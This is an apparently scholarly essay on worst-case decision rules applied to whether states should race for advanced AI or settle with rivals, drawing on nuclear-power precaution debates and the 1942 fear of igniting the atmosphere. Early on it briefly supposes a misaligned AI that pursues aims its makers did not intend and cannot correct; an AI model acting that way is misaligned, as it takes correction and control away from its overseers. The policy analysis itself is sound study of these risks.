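# Worst-case rules when both racing for advanced AI and settling with rivals could end in catastrophe

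## The choice between racing and settling, and what worst-case rules say about it

Worst-case rules are methods for choosing when nobody can say how likely the possible outcomes are. The simplest, maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Statisticians and economists have studied such rules since the mid-twentieth century, and computer scientists apply the same idea when they judge an algorithm by its performance on the least favourable input. The rules give clear advice when only one option could end in disaster. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case because both options that governments argue about, racing to build it and settling with rivals, could end in disaster.

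One option is racing, which means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to get there before a rival. The other is a settlement, an agreement between rivals to limit or slow AI development and share its benefits. The rivals could be companies, but most of the literature is about the United States and China. Stopping alone is different from both options. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of such a settlement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that if the United States paused without an agreement, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

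Racing could lead to a misalignment catastrophe, a disaster caused by a powerful AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot correct. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from a training process that sets billions of numerical weights, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. A developer in a hurry has less time to find out which goals the training produced. Settling could lead to betrayal, in which a party to the settlement secretly breaks it and gains a decisive lead or builds an unsafe system.

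Someone who expects to win a race needs a reason to accept a share instead. The engineer Eric Drexler offered one in a 2018 talk in London and again in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Suppose that advanced AI multiplies the world's resources a thousandfold, and that utility (the value people get from resources) grows with the logarithm of their holdings, so that every doubling is worth the same. If two parties each held half of everything today and the total grew by only 50%, a party that kept its half would get about 37% of the utility gain it would get by seizing the whole. With thousandfold growth, keeping half multiplies its holdings by 1,000 and seizing the whole multiplies them by 2,000. The base-10 logarithms of those numbers are 3.0 and 3.3, so keeping half gives the party 91% of the utility gain it would get by seizing the whole.

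The weaker party's position also depends on growth. A rival who ends up with a tenth of the total is much poorer than before if the total grows by 50%, but 200 times richer if it grows a thousandfold. Drexler adds that trying to take everything provokes opposition, perhaps a war that destroys most of what there was to win, which is a lot to risk for the last tenth of the gain.

Drexler concedes that the argument does little about people who value power over others, and leaves most questions of security aside. It also applies only if rivals make a single decision covering the whole expansion. If they decide year by year, over a few per cent of growth at a time, they are back in something close to the old contest over a fixed pie. The argument is incomplete as a guide to racing or settling, because Drexler compares shares that each side actually receives. A settlement delivers its share only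 if the rival keeps to the terms, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

### Three rules for unknown probabilities

In textbook decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under deep uncertainty, a decision maker can list the outcomes but cannot justify a single probability for each, so this calculation cannot be done. The dangers of racing and of settling both seem to fit this description. There is no record of earlier races to superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task) from which to estimate how often they end in catastrophe, and no record of AI treaties that a signatory secretly broke.

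Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, avoids the problem because it requires no probabilities. But it also ignores whatever the decision maker does know about them. A minister may be unable to defend a figure of 12% for some risk and still be confident that the risk is not 90%.

A set of priors can represent that kind of partial knowledge. A prior assigns probabilities to everything that might happen, and the set (also called an ambiguity set) contains every prior the decision maker takes seriously. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, motivate the idea with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportion. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people do not care which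 colour they bet on, but prefer urn A. No single prior explains this, because it would have to make black and red in urn B each less likely than one half. A set of priors can explain it. If the person takes seriously every share of black balls between 30% and 70%, then a bet on either colour from urn B might have only a 30% chance of winning, compared with a known 50% chance from urn A.

Maxmin expected utility turns that reasoning into a rule. It values each option by its lowest expected value across the set of priors. In symbols, an option f has the value

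V(f) = min over all priors P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of priors, u gives the utility of each outcome, and E_P is the expected value under prior P. In the journal version of 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person chooses in this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. One of them is uncertainty aversion: a person who is indifferent between two uncertain options never thinks a blend of the two worse than either, since blending hedges. Another, certainty-independence, says that mixing both options with the same sure thing never reverses their order. The condition that matters most below is completeness. For any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.

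The economist Truman Bewley dropped that condition in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), a paper that first circulated in 1986. He keeps the set of priors but uses a unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if its expected value is higher under every prior in the set. If the priors disagree, the rule gives no ranking. "Knightian" refers to Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not.

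### The standard example

A small numerical example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0, an honoured settlement 80 and a safely won race 100. The 80 means that the decision maker would be just as happy with an honoured settlement for certain as with a gamble that gives an 80% chance of a safely won race and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Drexler's arithmetic would support a number above 90, so 80 leaves some room for the delay that a settlement brings. Setting catastrophe at 0 is a convention, since adding the same amount to all three values, or doubling them all, would leave every result below unchanged.

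The chance that racing ends in catastrophe is p, and the chance that settlement does is q. In this example, the decision maker can say only that p lies between 5% and 30% and q between 5% and 20%, and that any value of p can go with any value of q. These illustrative ranges stand in for estimates that differ widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a single figure of 15% for racing. The expected value of racing is 100 × (1 − p), and that of settlement is 80 × (1 − q).

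| Rule | Racing | Settlement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Maxmin expected utility | 70 | 64 | Racing |
| Unanimity rule | 70 to 95 | 64 to 76 | No ranking |

Maximin looks only at the worst entry for each option. Both options can end in catastrophe, so both score 0.

Maxmin expected utility scores each option by its least favourable prior. For racing, that prior puts p at 30%, which gives 100 × 0.70 = 70. For settlement, it puts q at 20%, which gives 80 × 0.80 = 64. Although the rule is pessimistic and racing has the larger worst-case risk, it favours racing by six points, because a won race is worth enough more than an honoured settlement to make up for the added risk.

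The unanimity rule ranks one option above the other only if it is better under every prior, and two priors are enough to show that neither option is. With p at 5% and q at 20%, racing is worth 95 and settlement 64. With p at 30% and q at 5%, racing is worth 70 and settlement 76. In general, settlement is better only when p exceeds 20% plus four fifths of q. On a chart of p against q, that region is a corner covering about 6% of the admitted area. The corner prevents a ranking despite its size, because discounting it would require knowing how likely the different priors are, and under deep uncertainty the decision maker can't know that.

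The missing ranking also depends on letting p and q vary separately. The two risks share a cause, because if AI systems are hard to align, both an open race and a cheat's secret project are dangerous. Suppose that p and q rose together, from 5% each to 30% for p and 20% for q. The ranges in the table would overlap exactly as before, yet racing would be better under every prior, by 19 points at the safe end and 6 at the dangerous end, so the unanimity rule would select it. The case for treating p and q separately is that q also depends on how likely the rival is to cheat, which the difficulty of alignment does not determine.

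### A tie, a missing ranking and a verdict that depends on the set

These results show three different failures of worst-case reasoning about whether to race or settle, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Maximin scores racing and settling equally, at 0 each, because either could end in catastrophe. The tie holds whether an honoured settlement is worth 99 or 1. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) describes two people trying to meet on a street with four possible meeting places, neither knowing where the other starts. Suppose one of them will go to one end of the street or the other, depending on the starting point. Whatever the second person does, the worst outcome is a missed meeting, so maximin makes that person indifferent between going to one of the ends and going to a spot in the middle, where a missed meeting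 is certain. Maximin gives little guidance in a game of this size because, by Nehama's formula, more than 96% of all combinations of plans are equilibria, meaning that neither person has a reason to change course.

Only a change to an option's worst outcome can break a maximin tie, and even a small change is enough. If shelters and stockpiles made a catastrophe under settlement worth 1 instead of 0, maximin would favour settlement, even if an honoured settlement were worth only 2.

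The unanimity rule leaves racing and settlement unranked rather than equal, as a small improvement to settlement shows. Adding one point to every outcome of settlement breaks maximin's tie in favour of settlement, but the unanimity rule still gives no ranking, since settlement now runs from 65 to 77 and racing from 70 to 95. The rule gives no ranking across a very wide range of values for an honoured settlement. With these probabilities, an honoured settlement would have to be worth less than about 74 for racing to win under every prior, and almost 119, which is better than winning the race, for settlement to do so.

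Bewley fills the gap by assuming inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative beats it under every prior. Bewley acknowledges that rationality permits this but does not require it. In the standard example, inertia makes the choice depend on where the rivals start. With the same numbers, two rivals who are already racing keep racing, while two who already have a treaty keep it.

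Maxmin expected utility always yields a ranking or a tie, because completeness is one of its conditions. A tie would require a coincidence, such as an honoured settlement being worth exactly 87.5, which would bring both options to 70. The complaint that this rule cannot choose between racing and settling is therefore mistaken. Its weakness is that the verdict depends on the set of priors. With settlement at 64, racing wins as long as the highest admitted value of p is below 36%. If an adviser persuades the government to take 40% seriously, racing falls to 60 and the decision is reversed. The lower ends of the ranges have no influence, so evidence that p might be as low as 1% would change nothing. Adding a prior to the set can lower an option's value but never raise it.

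This matters more because the theory does not specify which priors belong in the set. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set contains the priors a person acts on, which an observer could infer from enough of that person's choices among gambles. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) stresses that a set inferred in this way need not match the probabilities that the evidence allows. A government facing the AI decision has no long history of choosing between races and settlements from which anyone could infer a set, so somebody has to write the set down first, and the verdict follows from it.

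In the same paper, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues use one set of priors to define two standards of rationality, which help show how strong a verdict of this kind is. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and they represent this standard with the unanimity rule. It is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong, and they represent this with maxmin expected utility. They compare the first standard to a criminal court, which needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to a civil court, which has to find for one side or the other. In the standard example, a government that chooses racing because 70 beats 64 meets the subjective standard but not the objective one. It can defend its choice against a charge of incoherence, but it cannot show a sceptical ally or public that settling would have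 been a mistake.

Maxmin expected utility also turns into maximin once the set of priors is wide enough. If p and q can each lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, the least favourable prior for each option makes catastrophe certain, so racing and settling are both worth 0 and tie again. The rule reduces to maximin for any pair of options, because an unrestricted prior can put all its weight on the worst outcome. Gilboa and colleagues show how severe the rule can be with an option that pays 1 in every possible situation except one, in which it pays slightly less than zero. When every prior is allowed, maxmin expected utility ranks a guaranteed zero above that option.

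If the upper limits on p and q rise together, racing stays ahead until both reach 100%, where the options tie. Racing leads by 10 to 8 when both limits are 90%, and by 1 to 0.8 when both are 99%. If only the limit on p rises to 100%, racing falls to 0 while settlement stays at 64. The rule therefore produces a tie for a decision maker who claims to know nothing about either option, but recommends settling if the claim covers only racing. Assuming complete ignorance about both options avoids any argument about which priors to admit, but it brings back maximin and the tie that the set of priors was meant to break.

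### Why both options share one worst outcome

The tie at 0 need not depend on conveniently chosen numbers, because racing and settling can end in the same disaster. A state that secretly breaks a settlement may build the misaligned system that everyone feared from an open race, and may well build it with less care, since a hidden project has to avoid outside scrutiny. If the two disasters were different, they would hardly ever be equally bad, and the slightest difference would break the tie and let maximin choose.

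Losing control of superintelligence would harm both rivals, whichever one built it. Roussel and colleagues model superintelligence as a contest between two states and treat loss of control as a public cost, which falls on the developer and the rival alike. In their equations, a state that pauses while its rival races still suffers the full harm if the rival gets there first and loses control of the system. Scher and colleagues hold that anyone who builds superintelligence, anywhere, threatens everyone. They expect leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project builds it despite an agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

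Maximin still ties racing and settling if a government fears a rival's victory more than a misaligned AI, as some may. Roussel and colleagues list three ways a race can end for a state: it wins safely, it loses safely because the rival wins and keeps control of the system, or catastrophe strikes both. The standard example leaves out the safe loss to keep the arithmetic short. When the safe loss is included, the rival can win under racing, because the state can lose the race, and under settlement, because the rival can cheat. Both options can therefore lead to the outcome the government fears most, whichever of the two that is. Maximin can separate the options only if one has a worst outcome that the other cannot have. Neither does, which gives force to the charge, familiar from the debate over nuclear power, that precaution forbids every option.

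Advocates of a settlement do not promise that it could be tight enough to rule out betrayal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that countries do not trust one another to enforce an agreement on themselves. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding AI chips. They name two main threats to an agreement: covert projects backed by states that have joined it, and countries that never join. Cheating could also get easier over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. If research on algorithms continued for five years, a secret project could need less than one two-hundredth of the original computing power. Their draft therefore restricts this research as well, which gives inspectors a second thing to check.

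So betrayal remains possible, and maximin judges each option by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Suppose inspectors cut the highest admitted value of q from 20% to 1%. Under maxmin expected utility, settlement rises from 64 to 79.2 and overtakes racing, which scores 70. Under maximin, both options still score 0.

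## Nuclear power and the charge that precaution forbids every option

Writers on risk argued about applying worst-case rules to nuclear power long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster defended maximin for decisions about reactors, provided that people can identify the worst outcome of each option and that the best outcomes are equally good. Electricity is much the same whichever power station produces it, so the second condition looks easy to meet. In such a case, Elster advised acting as if the worst that can happen will happen. A government following this advice would compare a reactor meltdown with the worst that other power stations could do, and would close its reactors if the meltdown was worse.

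Many people reach the same conclusion through the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious threats before anyone has established their probability. Critics answer that closing reactors is dangerous too. This claim can be checked, because Germany and Japan both shut down reactors after a tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and economists have since estimated how many people died as a result of the closures.

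### Deaths from closing reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how closing ten of Germany's seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017 changed electricity production. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records of electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and plant output, to predict each power station's hourly output with and without the closures. The difference is the estimated effect of the phase-out. The closures reduced nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Power stations burning hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest.

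They then calculated the extra pollution from the plants' reported emission rates, and used earlier European research on air pollution to estimate that it caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. These deaths, higher production costs and carbon emissions brought the cost of the phase-out to about $12 billion a year.

The figure of 1,100 is at the high end. A second calculation in the same working paper, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants, puts the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. That is about 540 deaths at the economists' value of $7.9 million per life. When Jarvis and colleagues published the study in a journal, they estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, and even the top of that range is below the original figure. More recently, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimated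 that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths by keeping all seventeen reactors, or around 450 a year when spread over 2011 to 2023. The estimates differ by a factor of more than two, but all of them imply at least hundreds of deaths a year.

In Germany the harm came mainly from coal smoke, and wholesale electricity prices rose by only 3.9% in the model. In Japan, higher electricity prices caused the harm. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, report that all of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the accident and that power companies burned imported fossil fuel instead. Household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on reactors for 28% of its power, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. Companies needed government permission to change prices and had to justify each request by their costs,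 so the increases did not simply reflect household demand. The economists could therefore isolate the effect of price by comparing regions. In monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities, they found that households used less electricity as prices rose, especially in winter, and that more people then died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014.

Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident did. Their figures for the 21 cities they studied do not support this, so the conclusion depends on extending the estimate to the whole country. They count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation, for a total of 1,362. The 21 cities hold 28% of Japan's population, and simple scaling would give about 4,600 deaths from the shutdown, but that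 assumes people elsewhere responded to prices and cold in the same way. Most of the deaths they attribute to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution against radiation. They left the comparison out of the abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021).

Closing a reactor can only prevent future accidents, so a comparison with the Fukushima accident would not settle the matter. Jarvis and colleagues do consider future accidents, and they find that even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal are far below $12 billion a year. But estimating accident risk this way means multiplying the cost of an accident by its probability, and Elster's argument is for people who think they do not know the probability. They could accept every number in both studies and still want the reactors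 closed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the worst possible accident at the closed German reactors would kill 50,000 people. The extra air pollution from closing them, at 1,100 deaths a year, would kill 22,000 over twenty years. Closure would save lives on average only if the chance of that accident over the same period were above 44%. Maximin favours closure whatever the chance, because 50,000 deaths is worse than 22,000. This comparison leaves out climate change. The phase-out added about 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and if warming could be catastrophic, burning coal also risks catastrophe.

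### Risks on all sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this into a general objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein objects to a strong version that calls for regulating any possible danger to people or nature, however thin the evidence and however high the cost, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". It forbids a nuclear plant because the plant could melt down, but it also forbids a ban on nuclear power because the ban would probably mean burning more coal.

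Nuclear power illustrates what Sunstein calls substitute risks. A regulation can also do harm by taking away a benefit, as when long testing keeps a useful drug from patients. Even its cost alone can do harm, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, the United States debated a limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. Sunstein calculates that a cost of that size could itself lead to about 30 deaths, on the most pessimistic estimate of how spending affects health.

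Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. German opinion fits that account. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) notes that 81% of residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. It suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power station.

Defenders of precaution say that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that is easy to refute. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a good reply in the case of nuclear power, at least if climate change is left aside. Several hundred deaths a year from coal smoke are a serious harm, but a person who fears a much larger nuclear disaster can rank that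 disaster as worse. Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that reacts to any risk at all, but not maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option and yields a choice whenever one is worse.

Racing and settling are a harder case for the defenders because both have the same worst outcome. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies Sunstein's objection to AI as part of a proposal for how US federal agencies should assess extreme risks. AI might find cures for terrible diseases or it might destroy humanity, and officials cannot use the principle to determine whether building it or refraining is riskier. The defenders can reply that going without cures is not as bad as extinction. The objection is much stronger when the alternative to racing is a settlement that a rival might secretly break. Phillips-Robins comes closer to that problem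 with the example of an official preparing for a pandemic, who asks which policy would rule out the worst outcome and finds that none would. Maximin then gives no guidance, just as it gives none between racing and settling, which both score 0.

Phillips-Robins's remedy is to deny that officials ever face deep uncertainty. They have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and every choice is an implicit bet on how likely the outcomes are, so they may as well make the bet explicit and improve the numbers. In the standard example, such a bet reveals little. A government that races is acting as if the chance that racing ends in catastrophe is below 20% plus four fifths of the chance that settling does. About 94% of the combinations of probabilities it takes seriously satisfy that condition, including some in which racing is more than four times as dangerous as settling and some in which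 it is only a quarter as dangerous. The argument proves that officials cannot avoid betting, but it does not give them odds they could defend. Phillips-Robins partly allows for this by asking agencies to back their calculations with a case in words.

### Where maximin is reasonable, and where it is trivial

Phillips-Robins also argues that maximin is too cautious. Under maximin, a regulator would have to reject a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives if there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major danger. John Rawls, the political philosopher who popularized the rule, never proposed it for cases like that.

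In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used maximin to choose principles for a just society on behalf of people who do not know what place they will have in it. Rawls thought the rule unusual and named three features that make it plausible:

1. The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very insecurely.
2. The person cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
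3. The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

The heart drug lacks the first feature, because the regulator knows the probability, and the second, because thousands of lives are a lot to give up.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these features into a restricted precautionary principle. Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. The first either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, almost anyone would take the second, and giving up a possible extra $50 to avoid being shot does not seem timid. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which leads to a separate argument about how plausible a threat has to be. Gardiner argues that climate change fits the pattern because the odds are unclear, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions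 is large but manageable.

Critics usually reply that such easy choices need no special principle. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), describes Gardiner's proposal as "arguably skewered on the horn of triviality". As Steel reads it, the rule applies only if the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and costs very little, and then many rules that usually conflict with maximin recommend the same choice. Sunstein makes the same complaint and doubts that climate policy is as cheap as Gardiner's argument requires.

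The standard example supports the charge, though not completely. If a settlement were certain to be honoured and worth 97, it would be better than racing under every prior, since racing is worth between 70 and 95 depending on the prior. Even the unanimity rule would recommend settlement, so maximin would add nothing. If the settlement is instead worth 80, as before, the unanimity rule gives no ranking, because racing would be worth more if its risk were at the low end. Maximin still recommends settlement, because 80 is better than racing's worst outcome of 0, and so gives guidance that the unanimity rule does not. But following it means giving up a possible gain of 20 points, and a government that minds losing them no longer meets Rawls's second condition.

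Rivals can betray a real settlement, and that changes which conditions hold. The first holds fairly well for both options, since governments can offer only wide ranges for the two risks. The second requires that people care little about doing better than the minimum the rule guarantees. It fails because that minimum is 0 under a settlement, as it is under a race, and everyone cares about doing better than catastrophe. Drexler's arithmetic would meet this condition if the shares were secure, because it makes half of a vastly larger total worth nearly as much as the whole. The threat of betrayal makes the shares insecure, so his argument doesn't apply here.

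Rawls's third condition, that the rejected option has an outcome one can hardly accept, is met whether a government rejects racing or settlement, so his conditions give neither side a reason to use maximin. The conditions would favour settlement only if something else had already made betrayal impossible, or had at least made its worst result clearly better than a misalignment catastrophe.

### Steel's test of consistency

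Steel combines Sunstein's objection and the charge of triviality into a dilemma. The precautionary principle is trivial if it means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but if it requires precaution against every plausible and serious threat, it often prohibits the steps it recommends. Steel argues that a minimum standard of evidence does not remove the problem, because the harms of the precaution may meet the same standard.

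Considering only the danger that prompted the decision does not help either. The philosopher Per Sandin has defended that approach by arguing that antibiotics before surgery are a precaution against infection, even if they may encourage resistant bacteria. Steel answers that a decision about good medical practice should not ignore resistance. The same answer applies to someone who supports a settlement while thinking only about misalignment, or a race while thinking only about a rival's cheating.

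In Steel's account, a version of the principle has three parts: a kind of harm, a standard of knowledge, and a precaution to take when an activity meets the first two. The main safeguard is consistency, which means that a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If several precautions pass, the cheapest is preferable under a second requirement, efficiency. Steel thinks that cutting carbon emissions passes, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which would not be catastrophic. The principle cannot justify a pre-emptive war, such as the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, if no version could consistently recommend it.

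Whether the German phase-out passes depends largely on how one describes the harm. If the harm is "more than 1,000 deaths a year", the phase-out fails on the estimate of 1,100 deaths and passes on the estimates of 540 and 450. If it is "an accident that leaves a region uninhabitable", the phase-out passes on all three estimates. The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Steel relies on the word "catastrophic" without defining it or giving a way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

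For racing and settling, the obvious version of the principle to try is that an activity should not be pursued if it could plausibly lead to a superintelligence that nobody can control. This version forbids racing, but it also forbids settling, because a state that secretly broke the settlement could build the same system. It therefore fails the test, whether it is used to recommend a settlement or to recommend racing as a precaution against a rival's secret project. Under this version, the choice is like Steel's example of Iraq, in which the principle supports no action, and unlike the example of the carbon tax.

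Other versions do pass, including some that name a narrower harm. A version directed against betrayal by a treaty partner forbids settling and permits racing, because only a settlement can end in such a betrayal. If the harm is instead a disaster caused by open competition, which only a race can produce, the principle forbids racing and permits settling. Each camp can therefore write a consistent principle that condemns the other. Steel's procedure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, prevents some of this by starting from a safety target and counting any failure to meet it as the harm. If the target is that nobody loses control of a superintelligence, both options can fail to meet it.

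The next step in the procedure is to choose the least demanding standard of knowledge that makes the version consistent. In the standard example, this step leads to a recommendation to settle. The highest risk of catastrophe that the government takes seriously is 30% for racing and 20% for settlement. A version that forbids any option whose highest such risk is above 20% therefore forbids only racing, while any lower limit would forbid both.

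So at least one version of Steel's principle recommends settlement without also forbidding it. But if an adviser persuaded the government that the risk under a settlement might be as high as 35%, the same procedure would forbid settlement and allow racing. This version also doesn't take into account how good the good outcomes are. Maxmin expected utility, which does, favours racing on the same ranges. And the government would have to call the agreement a precaution even though, for all it knows, the agreement has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe.

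### Sunstein's later concession

Sunstein has since become friendlier to worst-case reasoning. In the later article *Maximin*, Sunstein still thinks regulators should generally not follow the rule, because doing so is likely to reduce well-being, but lists circumstances in which it is attractive, including when officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. Sunstein has also written that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and has named AI as an example. Sunstein remarks that Elster's example of nuclear power now seems badly dated, and takes that as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

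Sunstein's concession is conditional. He holds that maximin makes most sense when the worst outcome of one option is much worse than the worst outcome of the other, when neither option offers hugely greater gains, and when following the rule does not mean a very large loss. The choice between racing and settling does not meet the first condition, so the concession gives no reason to prefer either. An official told to take strong protective measures would still have to decide whether that means signing a treaty with rivals or trying to stay ahead of them.

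The concession is more useful for decisions about how to race or how to settle. Suppose a government already racing could add safety tests that cut the risk of catastrophe by a third, whatever that risk is, but the delay would lower the value of a safely won race from 100 to 99. If the risk were 5%, the tests would raise the value of racing from 95 to 95.7. If it were 30%, they would raise it from 70 to 79.2. Racing with the tests is better under every prior in the set, so the government could adopt them without agreeing on a probability. Strict maximin would not recommend even these tests, because catastrophe would remain possible.

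## The 1942 fear of igniting the atmosphere: ranking two catastrophes

Racing and settling tie under maximin because the same disaster could follow either. The tie would break if one option led to a worse disaster than the other, or if one of the disasters were too far-fetched to count. American physicists faced a version of this choice during the Second World War. They feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and for a while some of them also feared that any atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone.

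The second fear dates from July 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The group considered a bomb in which the heat of nuclear fission (splitting heavy nuclei) would start fusion (joining light ones) in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether the same heat could also make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

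Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Bethe said he worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller. Nautilus dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but Oppenheimer's written summary of the Berkeley meeting is from August 1942, which fits Bethe's memory better.

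### Whether the air could burn

A nuclear fire spreads only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The fullest early calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They finished it in August 1946, after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Konopinski had already worked on the question at Los Alamos during the war, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) credits him with showing that ignition could not happen.

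When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments transfer energy to the nuclei around them, which pass some of it on to electrons. The hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists therefore looked for any temperature at which fusion would produce energy faster than the electrons radiated it away.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, every pair of nuclei that touched would react, and every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought likely. They gave the nuclei a target area of 2 barns, whereas the measured area for neutrons striking nitrogen was at most about an eighth of a barn.

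Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. A fireball less than about 57 metres in radius would leak too much energy to keep burning. Heating one that large would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. Trinity released about as much energy as the fission of one kilogram. In a bigger fireball, escaping light would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, a process called Compton scattering.

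At the end of the report, however, the three physicists wrote that they could not exclude a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted more work done because their argument was complex and had too little experimental support. In October 1945, Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled the question by calculating that a nuclear fire could not spread through the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

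### Compton's limit

The public learned of the scare from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. Buck reported him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He also named a chance of catastrophe above which he would have stopped the tests. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives this limit as three in a million and says the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as slightly under one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

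It is doubtful that anyone used such a limit. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier said in print that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place.

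Kent still thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because as far as Kent knows Compton never corrected it, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. But even if Compton gave it in 1959, that is weak evidence that he applied it before 1945. Soon after the war, Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", but he later called it impossible and "not a matter of probabilities". The physicists probably went ahead because they thought the calculations had answered the question, and the figure came later.

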